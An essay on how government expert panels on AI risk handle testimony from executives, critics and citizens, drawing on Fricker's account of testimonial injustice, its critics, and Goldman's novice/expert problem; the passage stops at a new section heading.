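# Whose testimony counts when governments convene mixed expert panels on AI risk

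## What happens to a claim about AI risk when a government convenes experts

Governments write the rules for artificial intelligence, but private companies build nearly all of the most capable systems and hold most of the information about what those systems can do. Few officials can check a company's account themselves. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by forty experts, concluded that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the technical expertise to assess the leading models. Officials therefore base their decisions partly on what company executives, academic researchers, civil-society staff and sometimes ordinary citizens tell them. Philosophers call a statement testimony when one person offers it to others as a reason to believe something.

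A mixed panel is a group of people of different standing whom a government brings together to give evidence or advice. The convener, usually a committee chair, a minister or an agency, decides what question the panel will address, who is invited, what witnesses must disclose, the order of speaking and voting, who writes the text and what happens to objections. These choices make up the convening design. Listeners can rarely verify a technical claim during the session, so the design considerably affects which claims end up in the official account.

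### Four settings

The most familiar settings are the hearing and the less formal invited forum. Politicians invite named people, listen to short statements, ask questions and judge the claims themselves. The witnesses don't write anything together or vote. In 2023 and 2024 a US Senate subcommittee held six hearings on AI oversight, where 21 people testified, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed the 15 hours of testimony.

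Members of a standing advisory committee serve for a term, and an agency sends them questions as decisions come up. The US Food and Drug Administration's drug committees are the standard example. Outside specialists look at a company's trial data and often vote on it, and the agency then makes its own decision. The EU and the US have both created AI committees of this general type.

The members of a scientific assessment panel read the existing research and write a synthesis of it, usually without recommending any policy. The UN panel works this way, as does the team behind the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries. These panels don't hear witnesses, but testimony still matters because an official who reads the synthesis relies on the writers' account of what the research shows.

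In a citizens' assembly, the experts are only witnesses. Randomly selected citizens hear them, deliberate and make recommendations. Researchers call these assemblies, along with smaller and shorter versions, mini-publics.

### One claim, from the question to the report

Suppose an engineer who has just left an AI company believes that "this model could help an amateur attack a power grid". The belief is based on a test in which ten volunteers with no security training tried to break into a replica of a substation's control network. Three got in with the model's help, and nobody got in without it. The replica had no defenders. The test provides some evidence, but for a narrower claim than the engineer's. Ideally, the final report would include both the claim and its limits.

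The question a government asks affects which claims its experts raise. If a ministry asks how hospitals should adopt AI, nobody has a reason to mention the grid, but if it asks about threats to infrastructure, the engineer's test is obviously relevant. Mandates can also draw lines in odd places. The resolution that created the UN panel confines it to non-military matters, so an amateur who attacks a substation presumably falls inside its remit, while an army unit that does the same thing with the same model falls outside. Scope also determines how much space a topic gets. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capability and dropped bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, all of which the 2025 edition covered. That choice helps the grid claim but excludes a claim about biased welfare software. They explain that other bodies,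 including the UN panel, cover the broader concerns, which is a fair division of labour as long as officials read both.

Legislators then invite witnesses who suit their legislative and political goals, according to *How Congress Gathers Information* (Ban, Park and You, 2025). *How Are Politicians Informed?*, by the same three political scientists, uses records of 74,082 congressional hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018 and finds that the witness list changes with the chair's purpose. A committee exploring a subject without a bill calls more people from universities, think tanks and government agencies. Once it has a bill to defend, it turns more to unions, trade associations and membership groups. The engineer's chances thus depend partly on timing. They may also depend on whether the committee has knowledgeable staff. After Congress abolished its in-house Office of Technology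 Assessment in 1995, the committees that had relied most on internal information invited far fewer technical and scientific witnesses. The paper's explanation is that committees need resources of their own to find and select experts.

Even if the engineer is invited to speak for a few minutes, a confidentiality agreement might force her to give her conclusion without describing the test, so a modest finding reaches the panel as an alarm without evidence. A convener who can take evidence in private, or compel the company to release the results, avoids that problem. The arrangement of witnesses also matters. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described a reckless culture at the companies at a New York City Council hearing in October 2026. A panel of current company staff told the same council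 members that their products improve daily life and that they are intent on safety. Both accounts could be sincere, but when two groups give prepared statements side by side, neither has to answer the other's evidence.

Lawmakers can repair this by asking questions, such as how many volunteers there were and who was defending the network, but they may not ask them. *Scientists in Congress* (Ban, Park and You) examined hearing transcripts from 1997 to 2018 and found that members of both parties grandstand more, using their question time to perform for an audience, when the witness is a researcher, particularly one from a think tank, and when the subject is polarised. Republicans did it more than Democrats and engaged less with the analysis, especially when the witness came from a university. This does not establish that members believed the researchers any less. Some useful questions also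 go unanswered. In New York, the company witnesses could not say how large the risk is, as *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reported. If the council had demanded a written estimate beforehand, it might have got one, or at least a reason for its absence.

Questioning can also make a claim stronger than the witness made it. Uptake means repeating a claim, relying on it or writing it into a panel's findings, and caveats tend to get lost in the process. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the senators in 2023 that AI might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems could not do so. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caveat. Leach chose her quotations to illustrate themes and did not count how often senators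 kept the caveats, so her work shows that this happens but not how often. Warnings could lose their caveats in the same way, with "three of ten volunteers, on an undefended replica" becoming "amateurs can take down the grid".

Hearings end without a vote, but an advisory committee may have to vote yes or no on whether a model poses a serious risk to the electricity supply. A member who accepts the test results but doubts that they apply to a defended grid has to pick a side, and a tally of eight to five records neither the acceptance nor the doubt. Members may vote sequentially, with later voters knowing what earlier ones chose, or simultaneously, with everyone committing before any vote is shown. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change avoids votes. Its working groups try to reach agreement through debate, and where they fail they use a fixed vocabulary of likelihood, describe the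 rival interpretations and attach comments from dissenters, as Bommasani (2025) explains in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*. Under those rules, the claim that the model threatens the electricity supply might be reported as "likely, on undefended systems", which is harder to quote but closer to what the test showed. Bommasani wants AI researchers to adopt the procedure, though he describes its rules more than how well authors follow them.

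The drafters then choose the wording. For the *International AI Safety Report*, the chair, Yoshua Bengio, has ultimate responsibility. The national nominees give only technical feedback, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic comment on a draft alongside civil-society groups. The UN panel's members published under a "broad consensus", with a notice that no member need endorse every point. That notice allows forty people to sign, but readers can't tell which sentences a given member would have removed.

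The members' text gives some idea of how the grid claim might end up. In one passage they warn that advanced abilities may let "novice private actors" misuse AI in cybersecurity and several other fields. In another they write that new cyberattack capabilities endanger critical infrastructure, which includes the grid. They don't link novices to attacks on the grid in either passage.

The strength of a claim in a yearly report also depends on when drafting stopped. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged it unclear whether AI had enabled substantial attacks beyond the attackers' own level of skill, which is nearly the engineer's question. By July the UN panel was describing models that had, on their own, found many unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers within a few weeks of testing that spring.

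The wording of a claim can change even after publication. When the United Nations launched its panel's text, its envoy for digital technologies, Amandeep Singh Gill, called the realities now on record "independently verified, and impossible to set aside". But the panel's job is to synthesise existing research, and its members list several subjects on which they cannot yet draw confident conclusions.

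### Executives, critics and people who are both

An executive is a senior person speaking for a company that builds or sells AI. A technical critic is someone with technical expertise who disputes the companies' account of the risk, and may argue that they overstate it or understate it.

Altman told the senators that his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an engineer, resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that AI could escape human control. Within days Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Elon Musk all agreed that development needs to slow down. But the linguist Emily Bender argues that much of the companies' talk about the power of their systems is hype. Leach agrees, and objects that speculation about the future draws attention away from existing harms such as discrimination and energy use. If these people were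 asked about the grid claim, an executive might well endorse it while a critic called it inflated.

Individual witnesses are hard to classify too. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the senators that AI able to match people in every kind of task would be worth at least $14 quadrillion. He had also signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. When Leach classified the witnesses by background, she had to list Bengio and the psychologist Gary Marcus under both academia and the technology industry.

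Company ties extend well beyond company employees. In social media research, a neighbouring field, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) reports that 14% of authors had ties to Meta. Researchers with ten years of company funding and collaboration declared such ties in only about 58% of their papers. Part of the problem is that scientists disagree about what to declare. Most know to report payments and shares, but their habits vary for past funding, joint work and privileged access to data, according to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025). AI papers funded by the largest technology companies have a higher citation impact, according to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), so a panel that works from the best-known papers may lean on company-funded research even with no executive in the room. Critics can be interested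 witnesses too, since they may have grants, reputations or campaigns at stake.

### Invited, believed, acted on

People arguing about who "has a voice" on AI can easily confuse presence (getting into the room), credibility (being believed there), and influence (having someone act on what you said).

Blumenthal illustrates the gap between the last two. He thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away and knew that experts had called for a pause, but he told a hearing that he did not think one would happen. Leach attributes this to a shared belief that the technology is inevitable, though Blumenthal may simply have judged that a pause lacked the votes. Similarly, Coxon told the New York council that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI, and his warnings had already drawn attention around the world. Yet *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold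 and Wu, 2026) had found federal lawmakers divided a few weeks earlier, and President Trump had since signed an agreement that relies on voluntary steps by the companies.

A company can also have influence without appearing on a witness list, by commenting on a draft. A politician can quote a claim because it is useful without believing it, so a claim's uptake is weak evidence of its credibility.

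A witness has a credibility deficit when listeners believe her less than the evidence about her warrants, and a credibility excess when they believe her more. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice about a speaker's social identity causes the deficit.

Evidence on how a panel's design affects what happens to a claim comes from several kinds of research, most of it outside AI. Philosophical analysis provides a standard for judging when listeners have believed someone too little or too much, but no estimate of how often this happens. Counts of who testifies, some of them spanning decades, measure presence but not whom lawmakers believed. The rules and published reports of AI panels show what conveners chose, but there are few such panels, and they differ in too many ways at once for anyone to isolate the effect of a single rule.

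Drug regulation comes closer to a test, because when an agency changes only how its committees vote, researchers can compare the votes before and after. But those committees judge clinical trials, and AI panels seldom have such firm evidence. Researchers who run mini-publics can go further by randomly assigning which experts the citizens hear and in what order. Those experiments are more informative about lay judgement than about ministers' judgement.

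Two other methods don't use the usual panel. One is to poll experts separately and measure their calibration by checking their stated probabilities against events. This works for forecasts that resolve within a few years, but forecasts of the worst outcomes people fear from AI don't resolve that soon. The other is to have experts who disagree examine the same evidence together and record whether anyone changes their mind. This comes closest to what the engineer with the replica substation needs, which is for someone from the company to look at the same ten volunteers and say what is wrong with the test.

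## Testimonial injustice and whether it describes expert panels

Anyone who complains that a panel believed someone too little needs some idea of how much the panel should have believed her. Pettigrew (2023), in *What is the characteristic wrong of testimonial injustice?*, gives an example. Cal, a visitor to Glasgow, can't tell whether the station is to his left or his right. Elspeth, who lives there, tells him it is to the right, and his confidence that she is correct rises from 50% to 70%. Given his background evidence, it should have risen to 85%, as it would have if a man had told him the same thing. He stops at 70% because he thinks women are worse at giving directions than his evidence supports. The 15-point shortfall is a credibility deficit, and because it results from a prejudice about women, Cal has done Elspeth a testimonial injustice.

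No senator can make this calculation after hearing an engineer describe ten volunteers and a replica substation, and Fricker thinks there is no precise science of credibility. Her account still helps us think about panels because it distinguishes wronging a witness from merely being mistaken about her.

### Fricker's account

Fricker's *Testimonial Injustice* (2007), the first chapter of her book *Epistemic Injustice*, begins with social power, which she treats as a capacity to control what other people do. A traffic warden has this power even on a day when she fines nobody, because the possibility of a fine affects how drivers park. Identity power is social power that depends on shared ideas about what it means to be, for example, a woman or a gentleman.

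Fricker's example comes from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Marge Sherwood suspects that Tom Ripley murdered her fiancé, Dickie Greenleaf. She is right, and she has good grounds because she found Dickie's rings among Ripley's things. Dickie's father replies, "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts." He may mean it kindly. The remark can silence Marge because both of them know the stereotype that women are more intuitive than rational. Fricker adds that it could do so even if Marge thought the stereotype was nonsense. In a society where women never contradict men, Dickie's father wouldn't have had to say anything to silence her.

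Listeners can't do without stereotypes. Someone who hears a stranger speak has to judge quickly whether she is honest and competent, and may have only a generalisation about people like her to go on. Fricker finds nothing wrong with that in itself, but a generalisation becomes a prejudice when people keep it despite counter-evidence. As McWilliams explains in *Testimonial Injustice and the Nature of Epistemic Injustice*, the prejudices that most concern Fricker disparage a social group, and people hold them because of an ethically bad emotional investment.

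Fricker's other main case is the trial in Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Tom Robinson, a young black man in 1930s Alabama, is accused of raping a white girl, Mayella Ewell. His lawyer, Atticus Finch, shows that whoever beat her led with the left fist, and Robinson's left arm is disabled. Robinson then tells the court that he used to help Mayella with her chores because he felt sorry for her. This is true, but it ruins his case because the white jurors cannot accept a black man's pity for a white girl, and they convict him. Fricker insists that the jurors really believe he is guilty, rather than privately thinking him innocent and convicting him anyway. Prejudice has affected their judgement of what he says, which is why Finch ends his speech by murmuring, "In the name of God, believe him."

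Robinson's conviction is an obvious injustice, but Fricker thinks the jurors also wrong him in another way. Passing on what one knows is central to being a knower, so a listener who refuses someone's word out of prejudice insults that person as a knower. Fricker borrows the philosopher Edward Craig's distinction between an informant, who takes part in a shared inquiry, and a source of information, which an inquirer just reads, like a thermometer. She argues that prejudice demotes people from informants to sources. Pettigrew objects that Greenleaf doesn't even treat Marge as a source, because he would then have begun to suspect Ripley. Philosophers have proposed several other descriptions of the harm, but they mostly agree about what was wrong with Greenleaf's thinking, so a convener probably doesn't need to choose among them.

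The scope of Fricker's definition matters more for panels. In what she calls the central case, a speaker receives a credibility deficit because of the hearer's identity prejudice, and that prejudice follows the speaker through life, at work, at the bank and in court. Fricker calls such injustice systematic. Two other cases in her chapter look much more like expert panels. In one, the referees of a science journal have a dogmatic prejudice against a certain research method and mark down anyone who uses it. In the other, scientists at a large conference treat the few philosophers of science present as out of touch and ignore what they say. Fricker accepts both as testimonial injustices but calls them incidental, because the prejudice doesn't follow its targets into other areas of life. She adds that an incidental injustice can still ruin a career. McGlynn, in a survey also called *Epistemic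 Injustice*, points out that later writers have mostly missed how broad her basic definition is. It requires a prejudice, but not necessarily one about social identity.

A mistake made without prejudice is not a testimonial injustice. Fricker imagines an ethicist who looks up a new acquaintance online, finds him listed under medical sciences, and therefore gives little weight to his opinions on moral philosophy. He is in fact a specialist in medical ethics. He has a credibility deficit, but the ethicist has made an innocent error. Fricker says there would be no testimonial injustice even if the search had been hopelessly careless, although the ethicist would then deserve blame for sloppiness.

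### Correcting the listener or the institution

Fricker's remedy is a virtue in the listener that she calls testimonial justice. A person who has it reliably neutralises the effect of prejudice on her judgements of credibility. For example, a committee member might notice that he dislikes a witness, suspect that her accent is the reason, and raise his estimate of her credibility by about as much as the prejudice lowered it.

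Some philosophers doubt that there is a virtue of correcting for one's own prejudice. McWilliams reports that Benjamin Sherman questioned it by drawing on research about how strongly situations shape behaviour, and complained that Fricker gives poor guidance on acquiring it. McWilliams has defended the approach. But even a willing panel member doesn't know how large his prejudice is, so he doesn't know how much to correct for it, and on AI risk he may wait years to find out whether the witness was right.

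A different complaint is that the remedy is too individual for a problem that institutions create. In a 2012 article, Elizabeth Anderson argued that people can lose credibility unjustly even when no listener is prejudiced. Suppose a society denies some groups decent schooling, and listeners treat standard grammar as a sign of education. They will doubt a speaker with non-standard grammar on questions that take education to answer. The rule may be sensible, and the speaker might use it herself, but it makes people who were denied schooling less likely to be believed. Anderson also describes a shared reality bias, in which people who spend a lot of time together come to see the world alike and may not understand what outsiders tell them. She concludes that these injustices need structural remedies.

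In 2017 Fricker accepted that testimonial injustice can be structural, but only when it is pre-emptive, meaning that nobody asks the person to speak. Once someone speaks and meets prejudice, Fricker said, a particular listener has wronged them. McWilliams thinks this account doesn't adequately deal with the shared reality bias, which can affect people who are already in the room. Sanford Goldberg goes further, arguing that a listener may respond exactly as his evidence demands and still wrong the speaker, because racism or sexism has shaped that evidence. If Goldberg is right, a panel could weigh every witness correctly on its own information and still do someone an injustice. This gives the panel little reason to depart from its evidence when it estimates a risk, but the convener has good reason to worry beforehand about where that evidence comes from.

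Fricker has also changed her mind about whether the unequal distribution of information and education is an epistemic injustice. In 2007 she set it aside because she saw nothing distinctively epistemic, or related to knowledge, about it. She conceded after David Coady and other critics objected. Since 2013 she has separated distributive epistemic injustice, in which people get unfair shares of goods like information, from discriminatory epistemic injustice, in which others treat someone as less of a knower because of her social group. Testimonial injustice is discriminatory. A government that publishes its AI evidence only in English might commit distributive epistemic injustice even if nobody doubts a witness's word.

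Most of this work is theoretical, and little research applies the idea to actual oversight bodies. The closest is a study of ethics committees that oversee police use of AI, presented to criminologists in November 2025. The researchers interviewed committee members, police and data-science representatives, and community advocates. They argue that when technical expertise dominates the discussion, committees often undervalue what affected communities know. They recommend sharing knowledge with community representatives, training them, and providing intermediaries to translate between technical and lay perspectives, all structural measures of the kind Anderson proposes. We can learn from interviews who felt undervalued, but not how much weight their contributions deserved. Without knowing that, we can't say that they suffered a credibility deficit, let alone that prejudice caused it.

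Doan (2018), in *Resisting Structural Epistemic Injustice*, objects to Fricker's approach on more political grounds. He sees these disputes as collective struggles for recognition and self-determination, in which people want to improve how knowledge gets produced. Civil-society groups make roughly this kind of demand when they ask to help write a panel's question as well as answer it. Fricker (2019) held that individual and structural analysis depend on each other, so nobody has to choose between them. That seems right for panels, because a chair with excellent judgement can't credit a witness the clerk never called, and a balanced witness list doesn't help if members stop listening when certain people speak.

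### Is it an injustice to believe someone too much?

In 2007 Fricker mostly denied that giving someone too much credibility is a testimonial injustice, though she had earlier written as if it were. Excess credibility usually helps the person who gets it. Sometimes it is a burden, as for a family doctor whose patients expect answers that only a specialist could give, but even then the patients are hardly insulting the doctor as a knower. Nor does she think credibility should be shared out fairly like money or health care, since there is no fixed stock of it and the right amount is whatever the evidence supports. She makes an exception for a boy from a ruling elite whom everybody defers to throughout his upbringing. He may become so arrogant that he can no longer take criticism, and she thinks the people around him have wronged him over the years by making him, quite literally, a fool.

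José Medina replies in *The relevance of credibility excess in a proportional view of epistemic injustice* by looking at longer stretches of time and at relations between people. He agrees that credibility doesn't run out as food and water do. But he thinks judgements of it are comparative, so giving one person too much tends to go with giving another too little, and he calls the excess an undeserved privilege. Fricker's own example supports his view. She describes Robinson's trial as a "zero-sum contest" between his word and that of a white girl, Mayella, and a juror who believes Mayella too readily is already partway to convicting him. *A Critical Perspective on Testimonial Injustice* applies the same reasoning to real criminal trials, where prosecution witnesses from the dominant racial group may get too much credit and minority defendants too little.

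Jennifer Lackey argues in *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* (2018) that a listener can commit a testimonial injustice while giving the speaker exactly the credibility she deserves. Her example is a research team in which the men judge their women colleagues accurately but overrate themselves and one another. Whenever a woman disagrees with a man, she loses the argument, though she would have won if the men had judged men as accurately as they judged women.

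Davis (2016), in *Typecasts, Tokens, and Spokespersons*, examines how credibility excess harms the person who receives it. In one example, a man in a shop asks a woman where the dryer sheets are. She tells him she doesn't work there, and he answers that he knows, but she's a woman. In another, students stuck on an algebra problem ask an Asian-American classmate for help because they assume she is good at maths. The philosopher Uma Narayan, an Indian academic in the West, recalls students consulting her on Hindi films and Goddess-worship in South India, subjects she knew little about. Davis argues that the people asking treat the person as interchangeable with anyone else of the same type, and let her contribute only what they think her type can supply. Davis calls this compulsory representation.

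Luzzi (2023), in *Testimonial Injustice from Countervailing Prejudices*, argues that a speaker can suffer testimonial injustice even when given the right amount of credibility. In Luzzi's example, Kelly is a black lawyer with an upper-class accent, and Kelly's colleague Alex is prejudiced against black people and in favour of posh people. When Kelly makes a well-founded claim about a case, the two prejudices cancel out, and Alex believes Kelly exactly as much as the evidence warrants. Luzzi still counts this as an injustice because Alex reached the right answer through two prejudices. Even if Kelly has lost nothing, someone who cares only about accuracy has reason to object, because Alex will misjudge the next black colleague who lacks the accent.

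In earlier work Luzzi described listeners who accept a woman's claim as true while assuming that she doesn't really understand it. Something similar could happen on a panel if a critic's point goes into the report only after a company engineer repeats it. The panel would then have accepted the claim without crediting the critic with knowing it.

Pettigrew argues that philosophers who dispute Fricker's definition of testimonial injustice are looking for the most natural or useful concept near hers, and that Davis's and Lackey's cases feel as though they involve the same wrong as her own. He is answering the worry that arguing over the definition of a term she invented is like insisting that 38 ought to count as a prime number. The label matters less to a convener, because under Fricker's rule that listeners should match credibility to the evidence, giving someone too much credibility is a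 mistake whether or not it wrongs anybody.

### Four witnesses

If members of a committee accept the engineer's account of the substation test less readily than they would accept it from a man, and the reason is prejudice about women, this is Fricker's central case. Discounting testimony because of nationality is harder to classify. Pettigrew mentions someone with an unfounded belief about internet access in a certain country, who therefore assumes that people from there haven't seen evidence that is only available online. Members of an international panel could make a similar assumption about a colleague from a country with no AI industry. This might even be a reasonable starting point, since most countries lack the expertise to assess the leading models. But once the colleague has described the evaluations she ran herself, the generalisation is no longer relevant. A member who still gives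 her testimony less weight is resisting evidence, which is what turns a stereotype into a prejudice. If her nationality also disadvantages her in other parts of life, the case fits the strict definition.

It is hard to establish that testimonial injustice has happened. Luzzi remarks that Fricker took her main cases from fiction, where a writer can stipulate that prejudice was the cause. At a real hearing, the senator who ignored the engineer may just have thought that ten volunteers were too few.

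Davis's argument covers a case that a check for credibility deficits alone would miss. A panel might invite a black computer scientist who works on cyberattacks, welcome her warmly, and ask her only about racial bias in hiring software. The members credit her with expertise she may not have and never ask about the expertise she does have. This excess credibility is a testimonial injustice on Davis's account but not on Fricker's 2007 account.

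Whether failing to invite a critic is testimonial injustice depends on the reason. If a committee chair leaves her off the list because he assumes that people like her have nothing useful to say, that is the pre-emptive form, which Fricker recognises. If he leaves her off because he and his staff only know people from four companies and three universities, he may hold no prejudice, and only Anderson's structural version applies. The chair may also think the critic entirely credible but not call her because her evidence wouldn't help the bill. Chairs do choose witnesses to suit their purposes, as the congressional records showed. That can leave a committee badly informed, but the chair hasn't misjudged anyone's credibility, so it is hard to see it as testimonial injustice in any version.

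Places at a hearing, unlike credibility, are scarce, so it makes sense to ask whether they are shared fairly, even on Fricker's original view of credibility. If there are six places and sixty qualified people, fifty-four will go unheard, and most of them have no complaint. A critic has a better case when the same kind of person is left out of hearing after hearing. The natural way to check for this is to count who was invited to each one.

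Pettigrew separates doubting a person's honesty, methods or skill from doubting that she has been able to gather the relevant evidence. Critics of AI companies often face the second kind of doubt because they have no company data, and often it is justified. Someone who has only used the public version of a model knows less about the unreleased version than the people who built it. Believing her less on that subject isn't a credibility deficit, because she warrants less belief.

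The panel may be wrong about what the critic has had access to. Perhaps she worked on the model until last spring, or ran her tests under an access agreement that nobody mentioned. Then she does have a credibility deficit, but the error resembles the ethicist's web search and is not an injustice. It is also the easiest of these problems to fix, since the clerk only has to ask each witness beforehand what she has had access to.

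A panel member who believes outsiders can't know anything worth hearing, and who still believes it after an outsider's finding proves correct, is prejudiced, much like the journal referees who are dogmatic about method. Fricker's broad definition of testimonial injustice then applies, but her strict one does not, because the prejudice concerns how people work and won't affect how they are treated elsewhere, such as at a bank.

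Under the structural version, the question is instead whether the critic's lack of data is itself unfair, as the lack of schooling clearly was in Anderson's example. Companies can have decent reasons to withhold information, such as keeping dangerous details from attackers. But a company that gives access to friendly academics and refuses critics has no such excuse, and a panel that then discounts the critics for lack of access lets the company choose whom the panel believes. The panel can avoid this, without pretending that the critic knows more than she does, by requiring the company to give her or someone independent the same material.

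Panel members may believe an executive because of her rank, which is some evidence of knowledge. The head of an AI company can learn things about its systems that no outsider can, and members should believe her more on those matters than they would believe a stranger. They give her excess credibility when their belief goes beyond the evidence, for instance when they treat her job as a reason to trust her opinion on employment or power grids. Fricker would call this an error that wrongs nobody, unless perhaps the executive ends up like the boy whom everyone deferred to. Medina and Lackey would consider how it affects a critic on the same panel. Suppose members give the critic exactly the credit she is due but give the executive far more, and the committee sides with the executive when the two disagree about the substation. Luzzi thinks this is an injustice to the critic only if some sort of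 prejudice is at work. An inflated idea of what chief executives know might count as prejudice, particularly if it rests on the sort of people who usually hold the post, but an innocent overestimate would not.

Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner drew a better analogy with industry in an abstract for the University of Bristol's *Understanding Epistemic Injustice* conference. They grant Fricker that credibility isn't scarce but point out that influence is. Their example is diethylstilbestrol, a drug American doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage. Soon after its approval, substantial evidence emerged that it didn't work and endangered both mother and child, but doctors went on prescribing it for more than three decades. Holman and Bruner attribute this to drug companies' influence, which outweighed better sources, including the doctors' own experience. They also modelled a community of inquirers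 in which one member pushes a view regardless of the truth. In the model, honest members can receive all the credibility they deserve and still lose influence. Allowing inquirers to raise and lower their trust in one another helps, though an honest one may then come to trust the biased member over her own experience.

Like that community, a panel has limited time and pages, so it can drown out a critic whom every member respects. Correcting credibility deficits therefore won't be enough, and someone has to reduce the excess as well. The central argument of the thesis *Adjust Both* is that if members stop underrating the engineer but continue to overrate the chief executive by a larger margin, the chief executive still wins.

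Speakers can also lose credibility because of what they are talking about. *A Tale of Two Injustices* (Davis 2021) distinguishes prejudice against a speaker from prejudice against her subject, when that subject is associated with a social group. A panel would show the second kind if it dismissed evidence of errors in welfare software because it saw them as a minority concern, even if the witness were a white man. Dismissing a warning that AI could escape human control as science fiction may be just as bad an error, but it is less clearly this type of injustice, since the subject isn't associated with a disadvantaged group in the same way.

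### When doubting a witness is good judgement

Executives and critics may both complain of prejudice when panel members doubt them because of their interests. On Fricker's own terms, the case against this complaint is strong. A listener should match her belief to the evidence that the speaker is offering the truth, and that evidence includes whether he stands to gain from being believed. A company that will lose a contract if the panel judges its model dangerous has a reason to make the model sound safe. A member who allows for this gives the company's executive the credibility he is due, so he suffers no credibility deficit and therefore no testimonial injustice, even if he feels insulted.

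This can be hard on honest people. Fricker discusses an honest used-car salesman whose customers don't believe him because they rely on a generalisation that is true of most used-car salesmen. She thinks he is unlucky and that nobody has wronged him. Pettigrew similarly argues that jurors don't know whether a defendant shares their goal of finding the truth and are entitled to suspend judgement about it. Robinson's jurors went wrong by assuming he was lying, when they had no evidence for this and physical evidence against it.

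So a member who listens to an executive warily is like a good juror. One who has decided that company people lie, and whom no test result could persuade otherwise, is closer to the jurors of Maycomb County, although the executive will not suffer outside the committee room as Robinson did. If this is an injustice, it is one of the incidental kind. A legitimate discount shrinks when independent evidence supports the testimony. How large the discount should be at first is a separate and more technical question.

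Ishani Maitra objects to the idea that a reliable generalisation excuses the listener. She describes a rape victim who reports the crime to a police officer. The victim's manner seems shifty, the officer knows that shifty people are often lying, and he dismisses her without checking. Maitra thinks he wrongs her even if the generalisation is sound. McGlynn suggests that our reaction may be due to the officer's job, which is to investigate, but suspects that the victim would have a complaint against an ordinary listener too. Either way, the example bears on panels more than the used-car salesman does. A customer can walk away, but members of a government panel have a duty to investigate and often have the power to ask for the test logs. If they discount an executive's safety claim or a critic's alarm without looking at the tests behind it, they have done only half their job.

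Critics' stakes deserve the same scrutiny, but they are often personal or political and harder to define than a shareholding. Kristin Voigt, speaking at the University of Bristol conference, considered medical journals that encourage or require authors to disclose interests that aren't financial. Authors had declared their political affiliation, whether they smoked, and their class background. Voigt argues that disclosing everything that might matter can turn readers against sound work and imply that, say, working-class researchers are less reliable on certain subjects. A disclosure rule can thus feed the prejudice that Fricker describes. A convener who asks witnesses about grants and shares runs less of that risk than one who asks which movements they belong to. If a movement pays a witness's salary, that should be treated like a grant.

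## How much weight to give a witness with a stake in the answer

A panel member deciding how much to discount an executive's reassurance usually can't check the science. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice in that position can choose between two apparent experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence and has doubts about each. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, reviews the same list and argues that a novice would need expertise to use it properly.

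### Five things a novice can look at

Much of what an AI engineer says is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only specialists can tell whether it is true. A senator may still notice that one witness answers every objection while her opponent answers none, and Goldman takes this as some evidence of greater expertise. He puts little trust in quickness and polish, because a coach can supply both. Levy expects a well-prepared industry advocate to outshine a genuine expert every time, unless the expert is also a skilled debater. AI companies can pay for a lot of preparation, so judging witnesses by how they argue probably favours company executives.

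A novice can also count the experts on each side, but Goldman points out that a guru's followers add no evidence, however many there are, if they believe whatever he believes. Agreement is evidence only if the people who agree would have noticed if the claim were false. Twenty researchers who worry about the power grid, for example, may all have read the same account of the same ten volunteers. Levy thinks outsiders can't judge this, because good scientists rely on each other constantly. Co-authors often can't replicate each other's part of a paper, and it takes knowledge of the field to tell healthy reliance from herding.

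Credentials show what other experts think of a witness, but in a long dispute both sides usually have good ones. Levy's example is Frederick Seitz, a president of the US National Academy of Sciences who became an ally of industry campaigns to cast doubt on science. Credentials are also harder to use for AI because a risk claim tends to cross several fields. A machine learning prize shows that someone understands models, but judging whether three amateurs could get past the people defending a substation also requires knowledge of substations.

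Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which conclusions were unfavourable in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap might exist because companies pay for studies of their better drugs. But people don't always declare their interests. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that five of the seventeen people who wrote an article calling for evidence-based AI policy had company ties that the article omitted. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research. Levy adds that each side in a dispute accuses the other of having interests, and that academics do depend on grants and prestige. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, such as a habit of exaggerating its results to outsiders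 to win funding. Someone could accuse both company researchers and AI safety nonprofits of this, and a novice would struggle to assess the charge.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Hardly anyone can work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anybody standing there on the day will know who was right. Levy replies that disputes don't last where records are this easy to read, so track records can't settle the ones that persist. Researchers can score experts on forecasts about AI in the next few years, but forecasts of catastrophe don't resolve in time to help. A run of successes can even mislead. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth. An official who had called every launch safe would have had a perfect record going into that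 last flight.

Levy concludes that people use these criteria mainly to extend the trust they already have, so someone who starts by trusting the wrong people will apply them and stay wrong. That seems right for a citizen using a search engine. A panel is better placed because it has staff, has months to work, and can call a witness back. Levy allows that choosing between rival answers may take less expertise than finding one.

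### Turning testimony into a number

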